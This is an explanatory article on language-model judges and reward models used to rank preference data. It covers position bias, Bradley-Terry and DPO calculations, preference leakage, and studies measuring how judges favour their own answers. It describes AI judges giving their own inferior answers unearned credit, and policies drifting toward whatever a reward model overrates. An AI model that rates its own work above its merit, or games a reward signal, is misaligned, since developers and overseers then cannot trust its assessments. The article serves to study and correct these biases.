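# Self-preference and shared bias in language-model judges, and the use of separate reward models to rank preference data

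## How models grade answers and rank training data

A large language model can grade answers as well as write them. Researchers call a model that does this a judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". It takes a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. The practice spread from 2023 because open-ended answers are hard to check otherwise. No simple program can tell whether a travel article is engaging, and human graders are slow and expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, and of one from a leading model at less than a cent.

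Judges are used in both evaluation and training. In evaluation, a judge compares a finished system's answers with those of another system to assess how good it is. In training, a developer has a set of prompts with two or more answers each and needs the answers ranked from better to worse. The ranked collection is called a preference dataset. The labeller is whatever produces the ranking, which can be a person, a judge, or a reward model (explained below), and the policy is the model that learns from it. Labelling mistakes affect the model itself, not just the measurement of its quality. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and model-made preference data as less noisy but more biased. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a bias recurs across pairs, so the policy can learn it.

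### Judge prompts and the order of answers

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote a pairwise comparison prompt that Lambert still reprints as his example of a judge prompt. The judge sees a user's question and two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It must act impartially, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. It then writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees only one answer and rates it from 1 to 10.

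Both formats can include a reference solution. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand without seeing the answers.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of models grows. Six models make 15 pairings per question, and twenty make 190. Single-answer scoring needs only one call per model for each question, but it can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expect its scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge changes.

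Telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers does not reliably work. In one example, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first, each time calling it more detailed. To measure this position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer the first turn of each question in MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, twice. They then showed each pair of answers to several judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since a person might also see little difference in quality between two such answers.

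The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to count a win only when the same answer wins both times. A split verdict counts as a tie. In a large evaluation, randomizing the order also works, because the errors then affect both systems about equally.

Judges from 2025 and 2026 still need the precaution, though to very different degrees. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 (with its built-in reasoning switched off) and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a strong lean toward the second answer for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a collection of text summaries, and almost none for DeepSeek V4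 Flash. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.041 for the same Claude model on MT-Bench, so a position-bias figure from one task should not be applied to another.

Part of the variation comes from how close the two answers are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked for ease of reading, and found most of the position bias in pairs of nearly equal rank. Small, cheap judges can be very inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that 25.3% of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% from Llama 3 8B did not hold when the answers were swapped. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long texts.

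Rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order would not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' test, yet its test-retest reliability was 0.992. Swapping the order of the answers cancels only errors that depend on position. A judge that favours its own prose will favour it in either position, and so will appear consistent.

### Reward models

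A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a number instead of text. Usually, a small extra layer converts the network's internal state at the last token into one score for the prompt and answer together. Unlike a pairwise judge, which compares two answers in one prompt, a reward model scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, describes this difference. Because the answers are never in the same prompt, evaluators don't need to swap their order and score them again.

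Developers train a reward model on pairs in which a labeller chose one answer over the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, connects the scores to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that the labeller chose A is 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. Training widens the gap between the scores slightly if the choice was A, and narrows it about four and a half times as strongly if the choice was B.

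The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 0.82, so a single score means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt. The formula also has no term for quality itself. A reward model trained on a judge's choices learns to predict what that judge would choose, including choices that come from the judge's habits.

Some developers use a language-model judge instead of a reward model. According to Lambert, judges tend to score lower than reward models on tests built for reward models.

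### From a ranking to a trained policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) feeds ranked pairs straight into the policy, with no separate reward model. (A ranking of four answers yields six pairs.) Training keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measures how far the policy has moved from it on each answer. Write $s_c$ for the log-probability that the policy gives to the chosen answer minus the log-probability that the reference model gives to it, and $s_r$ for the same difference on the rejected answer. The loss that Lambert sets out then shortens, for one pair, to

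$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward replaced by the policy's shift in log-probability times a constant $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, the difference in reward is 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, so the next update on this pair has a weight of $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$. If this reward still ranked the rejected answer higher, the weight would be above one half. Every update pushes the policy toward the chosen text and away from the rejected text, whatever the labeller's reason for the choice.

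Online methods use rewards during training. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and each answer's advantage is its own score minus the average score of the others. With four answers scoring 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.33 = 0.67, the second of 0.13, and the last two of −0.40 each. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage, and a penalty in the reward discourages drift from the reference model. A developer can build a DPO dataset once and inspect it before training, whereas the reward model in RLOO grades new answers from the policy throughout training, so the policy can keep moving toward whatever the reward model overrates.

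### Three overlaps of role

Problems arise when one model, or one family of models, fills two of these roles. The plainest case is a judge that grades its own work, which can lead to self-preference, a tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares ways of building systems that look up documents before answering, used GPT-5.1 both to write the answers and to judge them. The researchers kept this overlap fairly harmless by pairing answers that both came from GPT-5.1, under different system settings, so a general preference for its writing could not favour either one. If one of the systems had run on another company's model, this main defence would have failed and the results would have been open to self-preference. The researchers also had each pair judged in both orders and, as a further check,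 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 50 queries.

A judge can also be related to the generator, the model that wrote the answer, as when a company grades its new chatbot with last year's version. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, acting as the judge, ranked another version of GPT-4 second. That version was fourth on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. This difference is consistent with a judge favoring a related model, but two places in one ranking is weak evidence, and a judge can disagree with voters for other reasons.

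The overlap between a judge and the model it grades is hardest to see when it comes from the training data. Suppose a small team has a large commercial model rank 20,000 pairs of answers and uses the rankings to train its own customer-service model with DPO. The team then uses the same commercial model to judge how often the new version beats the old one. The judge wrote none of the answers it is grading and may be unrelated to the model that did, but the new version has been trained to produce answers that this judge ranks highly. Researchers call the resulting bias preference leakage. A team can easily introduce it by accident, because a model that labels data cheaply can also run evaluations cheaply.

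An early result from Zheng and colleagues suggests that a judge's score can rise much more than other measures. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base model with no conversational training, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its average MT-Bench score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. This is not preference leakage, because GPT-4 had not ranked those conversations, and much of the gain was probably real, since people also prefer a model that can hold a conversation. But very little data was enough to teach the model a style that GPT-4 scored highly.

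### Measures of preference and agreement

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Researchers report it both with and without ties in the total. A model that wins 55 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 15 has a win rate of 55% with ties included and 65% without them.

The agreement rate is the share of pairs that two raters order the same way. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a rater picks the answer marked as better by a reference label, which is treated as correct. That label may be a human preference, a checkable answer or the vote of outside judges. Agreement also depends on whether ties are included. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 66% of votes with ties and 85% without them, while pairs of humans agreed on 63% and 81%. Random verdicts would have agreed on 33% with ties and 50%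 without them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that chance level. It sets the agreement that two raters reach, $p_o$, against the agreement that chance alone would give them, $p_e$, in view of how often each rater uses each verdict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks answer A half the time. Then $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. If both had picked A 90% of the time, $p_e$ would be 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Verga and colleagues treat kappa values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, though they note that opinions vary.

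On RewardBench, a set of pairs with one accepted and one rejected answer, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B matched the labels 82.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.616. They report a much wider gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench (85% and about 0.48), but that comparison is doubtful because their agreement figure excludes pairs that humans called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement at one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

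None of the agreement measures shows which model a judge's errors favour. For example, people might prefer model X in 50 of 100 pairs and model Y in the other 50, while a judge gets 16 of the pairs wrong. If eight errors favour each model, the judge gives X the correct win rate of 50%. If all 16 favour X, the judge gives it a win rate of 66%. In both cases the agreement rate is 84% and kappa is 0.68.

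## Measuring self-preference without mistaking quality for bias

A judge that usually picks its own answers may write better ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer doctors' questions, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own above only 18.8%. These percentages alone don't measure bias, because the other seven judges also put Opus's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom. Both models still showed some self-preference, placing their own answers somewhat higher than the other judges did.

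To measure this bias, researchers need to estimate how often a judge's own answers should win on quality. Their methods differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

### Answers that a program can check

Quality is easy to estimate for a maths problem, because a program can compare each answer with the known solution. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and short programming tasks with test cases (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of seven other models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

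Judges that solved more problems also chose themselves more often, with a correlation of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 on MBPP+. Fair judges would show the same pattern, so the researchers looked separately at the questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When a judge chose its own answer, they counted the choice as legitimate self-preference if the answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong. Later work calls the harmful kind illegitimate.

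When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on these questions in MATH500, the choice was legitimate 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly, and chooses its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Then 95 of its 99 self-choices (96%) are legitimate, but its choice is harmful on 80% of the questions it got wrong. The bias would hardly affect a comparison on easy questions but could badly distort one on hard questions.

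The harmful rate rose with ability on MATH500 and MMLU, and more weakly on MBPP+. Chen, Wei and colleagues contrast the 86% with the same judge's overall self-choice rate of 55%. This contrast probably overstates the problem, because the overall rate also counts questions that both models solved, where a tie is a reasonable verdict.

With an answer key, we can tell which answer deserved to win, but not why the judge chose wrongly. A model that has misunderstood a problem may miss the flaw in any wrong solution, not only its own. Models' accuracy in solving problems correlated with their accuracy in judging them at between 0.71 and 0.90, which gives some support to this worry. Open-ended questions also have no answer key to check against.

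### Outside judges as the reference

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a vote of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in place of an answer key. They call these models gold judges. They drew 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (everyday requests), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and a set of German-to-English translations. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give those answers. They count a positive score as self-preference. The judges under test came from different model families than the gold judges, so no gold judge graded answers from its own family.

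Subtracting the gold judges' win rate from the model's own can reverse a conclusion about bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, underrated them by 2.2 points. Without the gold judges, Qwen's figure might suggest a slight bias toward its own answers, because the Llama model gave them only 50.0% on the same pairs.

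Such a small difference means little, though. If a judge and the gold panel disagree on a quarter of 500 pairs, the DBG score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The gold judges are also imperfect. On 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model, human annotators gave the large model a win rate of 63% and the gold judges gave it 66%. But the humans and the gold judges agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, and their disagreements may not balance out as well for other models.

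DBG scores from different pairings are hard to compare for a further reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model. They write $\delta$ for the true gap in quality between the judge's answer and its rival, and $b$ for the extra credit that the judge gives its own text. The score is then the average over all questions of

$$\text{sigmoid}(\delta + b) - \text{sigmoid}(\delta)$$

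If $b = 0.5$ and the answers are equally good ($\delta = 0$), the difference is 0.62 − 0.50, or 12 points. If the judge's answer is far better, say $\delta = 3$, the difference is 0.97 − 0.95, or about 2 points. The same bias therefore looks six times larger between well-matched models.

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased and make better judges. Against Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that stronger models were more inclined to pick their own wrong answers. Both findings can hold because a judge may behave differently when its own answer is better than when it is worse.

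### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make that separation with a short formula. Acc is the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win, according to the reference label. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the judge's average probability of choosing itself when it deserves to win. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same average when it deserves to lose. The judge's overall rate of choosing itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc, the rate it deserves, gives the bias:

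$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\times\text{ILSP} \;-\; \text{Acc}\times(1-\text{LSP})$$

The product before the minus sign is unearned credit, and the product after it is unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons. The judge gives its own answer an average probability of 0.5 when that answer is worse and 0.8 when it is better. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the bias is 0.08. This is the difference between the 68% of wins the judge gives itself and the 60% it should receive.

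A judge can have a net bias of zero and still overrate many of its own bad answers. If LSP in this example were 0.67 instead of 0.8, the judge would overlook as many of its good answers as it overrated bad ones, and the two errors would cancel out. Roytburg and colleagues therefore study ILSP on its own.

Under this formula, even a judge with no preference for its own text can get a high bias score. If it picks at random, its ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, so its score is 0.5 − Acc. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, the score is 0.42, almost exactly the DBG score of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Random verdicts therefore give a high score to a very small model, which deserves to lose nearly every comparison with a 70-billion-parameter one, but a score near zero to a large model that deserves to win about half the time. The harmful rate in the maths tests covers only cases in which the judge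 was wrong, so this effect doesn't apply to it, and it can rise with model size while the DBG score falls.

### The verdict on another model's wrong answer

A judge that chooses its own inferior answer half the time may be biased or may be guessing. To distinguish the two, Roytburg and colleagues take each question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's and replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to that rival. The judge then compares this replacement with the same winning answer. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to the replacement, averaging over models if several qualify. They subtract this from the probability the judge assigned to its own losing answer, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

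In the example above, the judge gave its own losing answers a probability of 0.50. If it gives other models' losing answers 0.45, the excess is 0.05, and it would have given the remaining 0.45 whoever wrote the answer. Since the judge loses 40% of its comparisons, the excess adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to its overall win rate.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experimental designs with this control on 16 models and 9 datasets, for a total of 37,448 evaluations. Two of the designs came from the two Chen papers, and the other two covered news summaries and reading comprehension. The table shows some of the results. Its "other models" column is the difference between the published columns on either side of it.

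| Judge and task | Chooses its own losing answer | Chooses other models' losing answers | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
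| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The row for Qwen2.5-0.5B supports the coin-toss explanation. Its rate is close to one half whether or not it wrote the losing answer, so its DBG score of 41.7 points almost certainly comes from poor judging. Qwen2.5-7B on QuALITY was a little harder on its own wrong answers than on those of others. For Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval, more than half of the original rate remains, which poor judging in general cannot explain.

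The control also changes which judges look worst. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of choosing its own failed code before the control but the largest excess of the eleven judges after it, so the uncorrected rate would have been a poor basis for choosing a judge.

The paper describes its best-known number, 89.6%, in two ways. The abstract presents it as a possible reduction in "measurement error", while the introduction presents it as the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The results tables support the introduction's description. For each judge and task, they give the percentage by which the control lowers the rate at which the judge chooses its own losing answer. The unweighted average of these percentages is 89.6% over the 50 results that aren't on news summaries, and 93.5% over all 54.

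The share of the bias that remains varies between judges, so the average of about a tenth does not apply to each one. Where the excess is negative, the rate counts as having fallen by more than 100% (167% in one case), which raises the average reduction. A judge that guesses also starts at about 50%, so the control was bound to remove a great deal wherever the judges were unsure. The number of results that remain significant after the control is more useful than the average. In 28 of the 54 results, mostly from larger models and the Qwen2.5 family, the excess is still significantly above zero, and it ranges from about 3% of the original rate to just over half.

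Some of the remaining figures are based on few questions because strong models make few mistakes. The MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from 20 questions, and the MMLU result for Llama-3.3-70B comes from 58. The QuALITY test used more than 2,000.

The method also assumes that the losing answers are equally bad. This is reasonable in maths, although some wrong solutions look more convincing than others. It is much less reasonable for summaries, since one may lose narrowly and another by a wide margin. The comparison summaries for GPT-4 came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. If these were better than GPT-4's own but still worse than the winning summary, a fair judge would prefer them more often. That could explain the large negative excess in the last row of the table, so the excess is poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own writing.

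Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. A judge that also favoured models from its own family would make the control answers look too attractive, but leaving those models out made little difference. They also restricted the comparison to other models' answers with the same wrong result as the judge's, and separately to the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the maths, MMLU and programming tasks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B was 12.8 points with all comparison models and about 7.9 under either restriction. For Qwen2.5-32B it dropped from 11.6 points to 3.9 with the two closest models, a value no larger than its standard error. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain, even where the direction holds.

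The control also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. With the control, the results are mixed. When the judge reasoned first, the excess fell from 23.3 points to 9.7 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500. The runs with and without reasoning used very different numbers of questions, so part of these changes may come from differences in the questions.

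### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach compares answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

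Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with between 1,004 and 1,396 pairs per judge. A choice counted only if the judge picked its own answer in both orders. For a baseline, the same judge compared two equal answers by other models. The researchers marked one in advance as the target and recorded how often the judge picked it in both orders. The bias is the rate at which the judge picked its own answers minus this baseline.

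Of the 20 models, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias, at 0.307. It chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 19.3% and 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of others. A model's bias had no clear relation to the quality of its answers.

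Subtracting the baseline corrects for position bias and indecision. It does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either of the two outside answers could have been the target, so over many pairs the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. LongCat's baseline of 43.4%, for instance, implies consistent verdicts on about 87% of outside pairs. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will choose its own far more often than it chooses the target, and the method will report self-preference even though the judge would treat anyone's long answer the same way.

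The scores used to decide whether two answers are equal in quality are also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, about twice the margin within which two answers count as equal. Three experts also grouped 1,000 answers, chosen with a preference for close cases, by quality. Their groups matched the automatic labels of equal and unequal on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable for hard cases but still leaves about a fifth of those labels in dispute.

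A bias near zero can also come from a judge that barely distinguishes between answers. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of −0.001, but it picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the target equally rarely. Its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order of the answers. To detect such judges, Yang and colleagues gave each one 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Llama-3.2-3B picked the better answer in 51% of them, no better than chance. Thirteen of the 20 models reached 80%. Of these, six had a bias above 0.08, four below −0.08 and three in between.

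The same paper tests a remedy. Instead of asking for one overall verdict, the researchers had the judge choose between the two answers on each of the five criteria, and the answer that won on at least three became the winner. They report that this lowered self-preference by 31.5% on average without making the judges noticeably worse at telling good answers from bad. They tested only four models, all of which started with a high bias. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have fallen much less, by between a tenth and a fifth on average, depending on how the paper computed its mean. For those three, that is a change of 0.02 to 0.04, about one to two times the typical standard error of the measure. The paper reports that all four reductions are significant, but LongCat accounts for most of the average reduction.

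### One answer, eight judges

The medical experiment at the start of this section compares how different judges rank the same answer. Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each of the eight models then ranked all eight answers, with names hidden and the order shuffled. Answer Rank Bias is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven models minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2.

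Every judge favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26) out of a possible seven. The average places in the table are calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Judge | Own answer beats competitors | Own answer's place, by its author | Own answer's place, by the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
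| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both ranked their own answers near the top. The outside judges gave Opus's answers a similar rank but put Sol's in the middle of the field. Because the outside judges already placed Opus's answers second on average, Opus's bias could not have been much larger than it was.

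Scores and rankings can give opposite results on self-preference. Besides ranking the answers, each judge scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge that scores every answer harshly will also give its own answers low scores, but this harshness doesn't affect its ranking. Studies that measure self-preference only by scores can therefore miss it or even report the opposite.

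The bias persisted in three further tests. When judges worked without the scoring criteria on 100 of the questions, it averaged +1.26 places, so the criteria were not causing it. When the researchers showed the judges who had written each answer, on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The bias evidently doesn't depend on a visible name, but it remains unclear whether judges recognise their own text or simply find familiar wording easier to approve. In 200 simulated patient consultations of two to eight turns, the bias was smaller but still positive, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The study comprises 13,760 judgments in total.

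Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same text controls for quality more completely than matching different answers. However, the outside judges are not neutral, because each also has an answer in the ranking, and raising its own answer pushes the others down. If all eight judges raise their own answers by the same number of places, each judge's seven other answers drop by a seventh of that number on average, so the measured bias is eight sevenths of the true shift. A measured bias of 1.22 would then correspond to a true shift of about 1.07. The correction is modest, and using judges with no answers in the ranking would make it unnecessary.

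Taste is a harder problem here, as it was for Yang and colleagues. A model that values completeness highly as a judge, for example, may also write unusually complete answers. It would then rank its own answers higher than the outside judges do, even if it applied the same standard to every answer. Across the whole panel, answers ranked about 1.3 places higher for each doubling of length, so the judges clearly respond to features of this kind. Whether the cause is taste or bias, the effect is harmful for a developer who wants a fair ranking, but the remedy may differ.

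The study also lacks an independent assessment of the answers because the researchers had not finished a blinded review by physicians. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers three places higher than seven other models do. Sol most likely overrates its answers, but only the physicians' review could rule out that the other seven models underrate them.

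## Why a judge favours its own answers

In a blind test, the judge sees no author's name, so any preference for its own answer must come from the text. The judge may recognise the text as its own and reward it for that, or it may favour familiar wording, whoever wrote it. When the prompt names an answer's author, the judge may respond to that label regardless of the text.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If recognition is the cause, a judge should favour its own answer over an equally familiar one by another model, and should stop doing so when it can't tell which answer is its own. If familiarity is the cause, the judge should overrate any text it would have been likely to write, without favouring its own answer over equally familiar text. If labels matter, changing the label on a text should change its score. The label prediction is the easiest to test and has the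 clearest support, but labels cannot explain self-preference in blind tests. Experiments using blind tests have mostly failed to separate recognition from familiarity, and some results suggest the simpler explanation that a judge that gets a question wrong will often also rate its wrong answer as correct.

### Recognition

The recognition hypothesis comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two datasets, XSUM (one-sentence summaries) and CNN/DailyMail (summaries of a few short lines). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, then summarised the same articles. The researchers showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which it preferred. They showed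 each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary.

Without special training, GPT-4 told its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did little better than guessing. GPT-4 also had the strongest self-preference, giving its own summary an average probability of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Recognition was much harder when a model saw only one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 then had any real ability to tell authors apart, and it rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it was.

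Three models are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers changed how well the models recognised their own summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further) on 500 examples of the recognition task, and report over 90% accuracy for both. The detailed results support this for GPT-3.5, which gave the right summary an average probability of 0.90 on XSUM and 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail after training on the same dataset. Llama 2's best figure was 0.79, so the claim seems overstated for that model.

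Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail, for example, raised its self-recognition on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.96 and its self-preference from 0.43 to 0.97.

The training might have affected preferences in some other way, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on three unrelated tasks: picking the longer of two summaries, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. These control models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference, which the researchers take as evidence that the link is real.

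The controls may also show only that training on one prompt affects answers to similar prompts. After training on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 gave its own summaries a probability of 0.17 when asked which one it wrote, and 0.19 when asked which one it preferred. Both prompts show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2", as the training prompt did, so the model may have kept picking by length whatever the question. A model trained to pick its own summary could likewise have kept doing so when asked which one it preferred. The straight-line relationship between recognition and preference would then reflect this effect of training, and would explain little about why an ordinary judge favours its own text.

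The researchers don't claim to have proved that recognition causes self-preference. Proof, in their view, would need tools for tracing causes inside a language model that did not yet exist. Ruling out other explanations is of limited use, because some of them may be part of recognition itself. For example, if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, training it to notice wordiness would raise both recognition and self-preference, but wordiness would not be a rival explanation. They did rule out one reverse explanation, that training had improved the models' summaries and so made them easier to recognise, because judges showed no general preference for the summaries that models wrote after training.

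The training experiments measure how well a model recognises its own text across a whole dataset, so they cannot show that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognised that summary. Before training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written an XSUM summary did correlate with its preference for that summary (0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings), but the controls don't test that link.

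### Familiarity

Perplexity is the usual measure of how familiar a text is to a model. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability in view of the text before it. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

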